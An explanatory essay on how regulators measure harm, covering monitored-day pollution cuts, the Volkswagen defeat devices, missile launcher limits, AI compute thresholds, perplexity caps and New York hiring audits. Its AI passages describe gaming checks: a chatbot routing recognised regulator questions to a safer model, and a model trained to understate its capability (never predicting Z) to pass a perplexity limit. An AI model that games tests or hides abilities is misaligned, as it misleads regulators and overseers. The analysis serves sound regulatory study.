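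### Pollution on unmonitored days in the United States

Monitoring only some of the time can lead to the same behaviour as monitoring only some places. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors of particle pollution operate only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes before the year begins. This schedule saves a modest amount of money. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run this way and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

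In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution around monitors that sampled only every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on sampling days than on other days. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause. Sites with daily monitors showed no gap, and at other sites the gap disappeared after the monitor was shut down.

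The gap exceeded 7 percent, far above the average, when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero after a period of good air. A county that breaks the limit faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for highways. Local governments may help coordinate the response. On days when the monitors were running, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less.

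Even a gap of this size can change the verdict. Suppose the limit for a county's average is 15 micrograms, and the air contains 16 micrograms on unmonitored days but 7 percent less, or 14.9, on monitored days. The true average is

(5 × 16 + 14.9)/6 = 15.8,

which is over the limit. The monitor records 14.9, so the county passes. Real counties would seldom gain this much, because the legal average covers three years and the large gaps appeared only at critical times.

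Zou's evidence suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days without polluting more on other days. The schedule therefore reduced pollution slightly, but it also made the measured average misleading. Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity to cut back only on monitored days. A random schedule would make those days harder to predict, but the agency had judged one too costly to administer.

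### The equivalent for a chatbot

The Chinese readings were useful because the specification gap was small. If nobody has interfered with the sampler, a low reading means the air at that spot is clean. Officials could try any method, and the monitor would show whether it worked. Proof that the medicines chatbot ran its filter is more like proof that a factory switched on its smokestack scrubber, which reveals little about the air outside.

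Counting the chatbot's dangerous answers would be harder than weighing particles, because people would first have to decide which answers are dangerous. The choice of questions would also matter, because if the regulator examined only those about painkillers, the company would have an incentive to improve those answers and neglect its advice on heart medicines.

The regulator would also need an outside check, like the satellites. Poison control centres could help if they asked callers where they had found the dose. Their records would be incomplete, but the company could not edit them.

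Improving only the monitored results may be much easier for an AI company than for a city. A mayor who wants clean air on a particular day or street has to close a factory or stop traffic. A chatbot company that could recognise the regulator's questions would only need to send them to a more careful model. Zou compares the cleaner air on monitored days to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars polluted far less during official tests than on the road.

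## Diesel emissions tests before and after the Volkswagen scandal

Volkswagen could build cars that kept emissions low during the official test because everyone in the industry knew exactly what the test involved. A new model needs official approval before it goes on sale in the European Union, and until September 2017 the only exhaust test it had to pass took place in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds called a test cycle, while instruments analysed its exhaust.

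Legally, a diesel car was clean if its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs, stayed below a limit during this cycle. The EU cut that limit in stages from 500 milligrams per kilometre to 80. But on the road, NOx emissions from new diesels rose for a long time as the limits tightened, according to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025).

### Why a fixed cycle is easy to design for

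A legal limit needs a test that gives the same car the same result each time. If a car failed on the road, its maker could blame a steep hill or an impatient driver. Testing in a laboratory removes these excuses and lets regulators compare different makers' cars fairly.

Because of the same precision, engineers know which conditions matter. The current laboratory cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers just over 23 kilometres at an average of 45 kilometres an hour, according to *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*, a British government report on the unit's 2023 tests. Reducing fuel use at the speeds in the cycle improves a car's official figure. A manager may see little point in reducing it on a long mountain climb, which the regulator does not measure.

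Such optimisation was legal, and its probable effect is clearest for carbon dioxide (CO₂). Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, report that cars first registered in 2001 emitted 4 percent more CO₂ on the road than their official figures, and those first registered in 2016 about 37 percent more. Buyers therefore spent more on fuel than they expected, and governments that tax cars by their official emissions collected less revenue.

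Designing for the test explains only part of the gap. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research, confirms that driving style, traffic and the car's configuration also have a strong influence. But the gap grew ninefold in 15 years, more likely because carmakers became better at the test than because drivers' habits changed.

### Fraud, found from outside

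ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) describes how Volkswagen installed software in nearly 11 million diesel vehicles that detected a laboratory test and temporarily changed how the engine ran, so that NOx emissions fell below the limit. On the road, the cars emitted up to 35 times the limit. The law allowed carmakers to tune an engine for the test cycle but prohibited these "defeat devices". Volkswagen had previously paid $120,000 to settle an American case over such devices in its 1973 models.

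The discovery of Volkswagen's fraud began with a project set up for another purpose. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet low NOx limits. It decided to test European diesels sold in the United States, where the limit was stricter. It gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to do the tests, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

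Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars around California with a portable analyser connected to the exhaust and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Half the US limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
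| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on a mountain route |

The laboratory results came about partly by luck. The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to California because it could find cars there. The state's regulator had a laboratory and tested both Volkswagens on the official cycle. Both passed in the laboratory but failed on the road. The BMW kept its emissions low on most of the same routes, so traffic could not explain the difference.

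Thompson and colleagues stressed that three cars were too few for a general conclusion. Their measurements revealed a discrepancy but not its cause, and it took authorities with legal powers to obtain the explanation. In September 2015, 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a defeat device. The US Environmental Protection Agency credited the study with raising the question, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

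European authorities had less excuse for being surprised, because the European Commission's own scientists had measured excessive NOx on the road since 2012, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). An inquiry by the European Parliament blamed weak enforcement as well as weak tests. It found that member states had not withdrawn any approvals or ordered any recalls, according to the findings reproduced by Parltrack. As with China's air monitors, accurate readings had little effect until somebody with power acted on them.

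The line between lawful design and fraud was also less clear for the rest of the industry. The inquiry found that most diesel vehicles seemed to use a defeat strategy. The ICCT later reassessed test results and judged emissions suspicious in 85 percent of tests on diesels approved under the Euro 5 standard and 77 percent of tests on those approved in the first years of its successor, Euro 6. FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe’s roads* says that the strategies behind the most extreme results may now count as prohibited devices.

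### Road tests and the dispute over their limits

The Commission had been working on a road test since 2007. The first rules passed in May 2015, four months before the scandal broke, but they only required carmakers to measure and report emissions. A second set, passed in October 2015, added a binding limit. Since September 2017, every new model has had to pass a test of one and a half to two hours on public roads, in normal traffic, as well as a new laboratory test. Traffic differs on every trip, so engineers can no longer tune a car to one known schedule of speeds.

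The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a number called the conformity factor, as DieselNet's technical guide *EU* explains. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, it has fallen in three steps:

| Stage | Start | Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Euro 6d | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
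| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Measurement error explains less than half of the first allowance, although the official reason for the factor was that portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory. The same rules included a later factor of 1.5, with the extra 0.5 allowed for measurement error. The other 0.6 in the temporary factor of 2.1 was therefore a concession to carmakers.

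Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued in 2016, arguing that the regulation would prevent them from restricting some cars on their streets, according to Climate Case Chart's *Ville de Paris and Others v European Commission*. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission alone had no authority to introduce the factors. The European Parliament then voted to abolish them by September 2022, but the member states' governments replied that the instruments were still too inaccurate.

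The legal question never received a final answer, because the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the regulation did not directly concern the cities and they therefore had no right to bring the case (*The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). Better estimates of measurement error did more to narrow the dispute. The Joint Research Centre suggested an allowance for this error of 32 percent in 2020 and 23 percent in 2021, and the rules now allow 10 percent.

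After a car goes on sale, its maker must show that the car still meets the road limit for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres. A 2018 law requires member states and the Commission to test cars already on the market and check them for defeat devices. A carmaker that passes the approval test must therefore expect further tests by people it did not choose.

The road test still has a specification gap, because a car could comply with all its rules and pollute heavily on a freezing day in the mountains. The test counts only trips within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and testers divide the result by 1.6 when cold weather counts as "extended" conditions. ICCT (2022) describes a later change raising the top of the normal temperature range from 30 to 35 degrees Celsius.

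### Cleaner new diesels, dirty old ones

Before cars had to pass a road test, the typical Euro 6 diesel car emitted about 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in real driving, six times its laboratory limit. Heavy trucks and buses emitted about 210, according to ICCT figures in CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017). Regulators already tested heavy engines on the road, which may explain the heavy vehicles' lower emissions.

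The Joint Research Centre has since measured 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road. Some diesels made before the road test was introduced emitted several grams of NOx per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their NOx limits.

Roadside sensors check emissions independently of the official test. They shine a beam through the exhaust of passing cars and measure how much light the gases absorb. Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not*, analysed 359,502 readings from Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland. They used electric cars and petrol hybrids, which emit almost no NOx, to work out the smallest amount each sensor could detect. A large share of readings from the newest diesels fell below that detection limit.

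A Scottish study from October 2021 appears to contradict this. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports that only a minority of the newer diesels measured had average emissions below the road limit. Part of the difference may be statistical, because Yang, Rushton and Tate describe each group of cars by its most common reading. A few very dirty cars barely affect that reading but can raise an average considerably. The typical new diesel could therefore be very clean while some faulty or badly designed ones are not. The EU has proposed screening at least 30 percent of registered vehicles with roadside sensors to find such cars.

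Official checks also show why the range of conditions covered by the road test matters. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) found no violations in standard laboratory and road tests in 2023, but one diesel emitted a lot of NOx at high altitude, where its software switched off part of the emissions control. National authorities had approved that strategy in principle.

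The new rules did little about cars already on the road. The ICCT estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions are still in use in Europe and the United Kingdom. According to an analysis it cites, excess NOx from suspect vehicles accounts for 205,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2050.

### Carbon dioxide: measured on the road, regulated in the laboratory

The gap between official and real-world CO₂ emissions, by contrast, has started to grow again. A new, more realistic laboratory test reduced the gap for cars registered in 2018 from 30 percent to about 8 percent. By 2023 it had grown to 12 percent, according to fuel records that German drivers enter on a website. Data from the fuel meters required in new cars since 2021 show a gap of 19 percent. Díaz and colleagues think this figure is higher mainly because the meter data also cover company cars, which tend to have larger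 gaps.

Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, are much worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test overestimates how much people drive on electricity. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams of CO₂ per kilometre with the engine running and none on the battery. If the test assumes that the battery powers 85 percent of the distance, the official figure is

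0.15 × 150 = 22.5 grams per kilometre.

An owner who seldom charges the car and covers only 25 percent of the distance on electricity emits

0.75 × 150 = 112.5 grams per kilometre,

which is five times as much. Nobody has cheated, because the error is in the assumption.

The EU's CO₂ targets for carmakers still depend entirely on official figures. Díaz and colleagues compared the official change in new cars' average emissions with their estimate of the change on the road:

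| Period and cars | Official change | Estimated change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2020, all new cars | −26% | −12% |
| 2018 to 2023, all new cars | −28% | −15% |
| 2018 to 2023, without zero-emission cars | −16% | −1% |

Cars with engines improved by 16 percent in five years in official figures, but hardly at all on the road. Regulators can see this in meter readings from millions of cars, but they have not yet made carmakers' targets depend on those readings. The Commission must consider adjusting the targets from 2030. It has begun to correct the assumption about plug-in hybrids, and another correction is due in 2027. But a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposes suspending future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

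The contrast between NOx and CO₂ suggests that outside measurement works best when the legal limit applies to the measured outcome. The comparison is imperfect, because better equipment can remove most NOx, whereas CO₂ depends on how much fuel the driver burns. Even so, carmakers had to reduce NOx on the road to sell their cars, while they could meet their CO₂ targets without reducing CO₂ on the road by as much.

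### How far outsiders could measure harm from AI

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to the portable analyser is an ordinary customer account. A researcher could ask the medicines chatbot thousands of questions about doses, have pharmacists grade the answers, and publish the share that were dangerous. The result would not depend on any proof the company supplied about its filter, and the company would not know which customer was the researcher.

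Outside testers of AI models have less secure access than the West Virginia team had. The team had physical possession of the cars, whereas an AI company can replace its model overnight or close the account of a user who asks too many strange questions. Laws that require developers to give outside testers access could help, but a tester whom the company can identify loses the advantage of looking like an ordinary customer.

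Rare harms are a bigger obstacle. Three cars were enough to raise the alarm because the Volkswagens exceeded the limit on every route. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions. The chance that a researcher who asks 1,000 questions finds none is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

or 90 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the researcher would need about 30,000 questions. At a million questions a day, the same chatbot would give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

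A roadside sensor can measure every passing car, but nobody outside the company can observe every conversation, and patients would object to outsiders reading theirs. The company could count harmful answers itself, as a car's meter records fuel use. Outsiders could then compare that count with conversations users chose to share, as Díaz and colleagues compared the meters with drivers' own records.

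Regulators cannot wait to measure some harms after they occur, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, because even one case would be unacceptable. Testers can ask a model for such help under controlled conditions, but a developer can design for these tests, as carmakers could for laboratory emissions tests. Regulators may prefer to limit something they can measure before any harm occurs, such as the computing power used to train a model.

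## Limits built on what can be counted, from missile launchers to AI training compute

Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before AI regulators did, because they could not wait for a nuclear war to find out whether a treaty worked. They also needed limits that each country could check without sending inspectors into the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Similarly, because computing power is easier to measure than danger, some AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

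### The freeze on launchers

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds a missile. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot count the warheads under the missile's nose cone. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers worked intensively on ways to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Both relied on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other surveillance that each country ran itself. The two sides also agreed not to interfere with each other's verification, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

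The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build new silos for intercontinental missiles or enlarge existing ones "significantly", according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The freeze restrained a real Soviet build-up. During the talks, the Soviet Union's land-based missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500, and it was adding roughly 200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. The United States had kept 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based missiles since 1967.

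But the United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a separate target. Article IV of the Interim Agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), let both sides modernise and replace their missiles. A missile with ten warheads could therefore legally take the place of a missile with one. By 1978 the 1,710 American launchers held roughly these numbers:

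| Missile | Launchers | Warheads per missile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Older land-based missiles | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

The table counts the Polaris's three warheads as one because they all fell on the same target. With one warhead on every missile, the same launchers would have held 1,710 warheads. The Soviet Union followed, putting the six-warhead SS-19 missile into silos that had held a smaller one. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, the growth in warheads seriously undercut both the 1972 agreement and its successor, SALT II.

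Satellites could not count warheads, which was probably part of the reason the negotiators left them out, but the United States also had a lead to protect. *SALT Treaties* attributes the missing limit to the country's successful tests of multiple warheads during a year's delay to the start of the talks, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. American briefing notes published as *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) describe the country as having "no ongoing program but MIRV", the abbreviation for such warheads. A government is unlikely to bargain away its only active missile programme. A ban on flight tests, which radar can observe, might have held back the technology without anyone looking inside a missile.

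The freeze did not clearly cause the growth in warheads, since the American programme began before the agreement. Without a limit on launchers, both countries might have built more missiles and put several warheads on those too.

### Counting warheads

Later treaties limited warheads directly, once the two countries had agreed to let inspectors in. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) allowed each side 6,000 warheads. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and the official total was calculated by multiplying that number by the missiles deployed. Inspectors could visit a base and check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number.

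New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and stopped assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors picked a missile at a base and counted the warheads on it, which were covered to keep their design secret. Better inspection therefore allowed a limit much closer to the danger itself. But relations between the two countries had also improved enormously by 1991, and a government willing to admit inspectors may also be readier to give up warheads.

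Even New START kept one crude rule, which counted each heavy bomber as a single warhead although a B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The limits of inspection did shape this rule, because bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons and an inspector would have found nothing to count.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens, a common estimate is

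C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 comes from the work done on each token. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the token, and the computer then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ training tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. If the developer doubles the tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶.

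Compute is a practical threshold partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and governments can try to track. And more compute has usually produced more capable models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) points out that laws on frontier AI largely depend on this link, and argues that it was already weakening as companies turned to other ways of improving their models.

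One way to improve a model's answers without increasing its training compute is to use more computing power when someone uses the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations for a 100-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a thousand times as many. The longer reasoning can produce a much better answer to a hard problem.

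Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. A student with 10¹⁰ parameters and 10¹³ training tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations to train, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold, and it can pick up abilities that took the teacher far more compute to learn. A regulator could add the teacher's operations to the student's total, but would first have to know which teacher the developer used.

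More efficient training has weakened the threshold further. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own may miss some powerful models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

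McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Developers usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons. Regulators chose compute partly because it can be counted, but in practice only the developers counted it. Satellites can find data centres as easily as missile silos, but their photographs do not show what the chips are calculating.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a small cluster can train a dangerous model, inspectors who watch only the large ones will miss it. Another user replied that McCandlish was describing most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶.

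Compute thresholds are also a poor guide to everyday harm. The medicines chatbot could run on a model far below either threshold and still recommend an overdose.

### Six layers of verification

International limits on AI would need much better evidence than developers' own estimates. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six ways for rival states to check each other's compliance:

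| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of the work they do | States may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and look for conflicts with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Trusted computers repeat part of the declared work, while sensors such as power meters check the total | Some of the technical problems are unsolved |
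| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Spies and surveillance look for violations | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The layers have to establish that the computing a state declares follows the rules and that the state has no undeclared computing. Ruling out undeclared computing requires inspectors to account for all the chips in known data centres and to look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. They base this on existing research, 18 interviews with experts and their own analysis, not on a working system.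 They expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

The proposal covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40 percent of that capacity on useful work, 2,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the proposal would cover such a run. The same chips would finish a run with a tenth of the compute in about two weeks. If algorithms keep improving, more of the models that worry governments could come from runs of that size.

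Baker and colleagues also restrict the proposal to rules on models, data and code. Inspectors would identify which of these a developer used and run the agreed tests on them. Such rules can cover much more than a count of launchers can, because they can apply to a model's test scores. States could agree, for example, to test every frontier model for how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to require developers to reduce any unmanageable risk before releasing a model widely. But the agreement could not include a rule that developers must "take reasonable care" until someone had turned it into something a test can measure.

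Proof that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a test, does not show whether the rule addresses the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this specification gap and leave the question to separate research.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to what a model can do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

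exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

For example, if a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed evenly among four tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

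Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would still apply to a developer who reached the same result with a more efficient algorithm. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that, for this reason, a member of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, considered it a much better direction than compute alone. The blog also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

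Loss would also suit cryptographic proof. A developer could commit to a model and prove its loss on a text the regulator chose. At the price Solberg reported for a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering a million tokens would cost about $16. A proof for a frontier model would cost more, and it would not reveal whether the developer had a stronger, undeclared model.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross a "common limit", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One example of such a milestone was a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence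 becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

### Objections to perplexity

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published the equivalent for Anthropic, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that a limit on it could redirect training towards potentially less safe methods. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and its developer rewards good results.

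Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to illustrate the problem. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that summarises many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
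| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum.

OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become far more capable. A limit on loss would have done little to slow that progress. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurements themselves may explain the curve's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

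The redirection that worries Kaplan is a form of displacement. A developer barred from improving pretraining has more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The limit could then lead to models that are just as capable but harder to make safe. How likely this is depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining, which nobody has established.

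Developers could also game a limit on perplexity by making a model look worse than it is, the opposite of what carmakers did in the laboratory. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but because it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. A developer could do this less obviously with a very small probability. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.80 and one token in a thousand contains a Z. Training the model to give those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ adds about 100/1,000, or 0.1, to the average loss. Its measured loss is then 0.90, which complies with a rule that loss must not fall below 0.89.

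An auditor who read the training code would notice a missing letter. Changing how models divide text into tokens, or training them to predict several tokens at once, would be harder to judge because a developer can have honest reasons for either. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should also try to train the hidden ability back into the model. A perplexity limit would therefore be less automatic than it first appears, because skilled people would need to check how a model got its score.

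Comparing companies is easier. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both the same result. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for all the companies.

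### The case for a crude limit

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support the proposal. They analysed a simple version in which companies would agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judged it good but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. They argue that even an incomplete limit would slow the growth of capabilities if reinforcement learning cannot fully replace better pretraining, although some effort would move elsewhere.

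They also compare perplexity with other commitments companies might make. Whether a company has kept a promise to write a convincing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, depends on who judges it. With a shared text and method, anyone with access to the model can recalculate its loss and get nearly the same number. Companies that distrust one another may be more willing to keep to a limit if each can tell whether the others have exceeded it. Soviet and American negotiators agreed to count missile silos for much the same reason.

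While a limit on training compute holds, researchers can go on discovering better algorithms that their companies do not yet use in large training runs. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If a company breaks the agreement, or the companies relax it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well, although research ideas are even harder to count than operations.

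As Faisal describes, Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures, including a capability score taken after all training has finished, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies and verify the figures on models that nobody else can access. These measure the danger much more directly. But an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI is easier to dispute than a loss on a fixed text, so the plan depends heavily on the auditors' skill and independence.

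The two sides are closer than they appear. Pachocki said one weakness of the idea is that it omits progress outside pretraining, and proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan supports sharing loss data. A regime could use loss as an early warning that a model needs closer examination, then use broader tests to decide whether it can be released.

It is still disputed whether a crude limit helps people agree on a better one or takes its place. Larsen and colleagues accept that a perplexity limit could crowd out other measures, but think the value of having any real standard, which companies could amend as its faults appeared, most likely outweighs that risk. SALT gives their view some support, since the two countries kept negotiating and eventually counted warheads. But START I came nineteen years after the freeze on launchers, whereas AI developers changed their main method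 of improving models at least twice between 2023 and 2026.

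## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a crude measure of bias in their hiring software but sets no limit on it, unlike arms treaties, which limit crude measures such as the number of missile launchers. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law also lets employers decide whether they have to produce any evidence.

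### What employers must do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify job applicants or candidates for promotion. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The rules reproduced in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) limit this phrase to cases where an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's opinion.

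An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

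No audit result counts as a failure under the city's law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, says in its guidance that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. The department adds that employers must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

### What the impact ratio measures

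The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is

0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 would require an employer with a ratio of 0.75 to post that figure on its website, but would allow it to keep using the tool.

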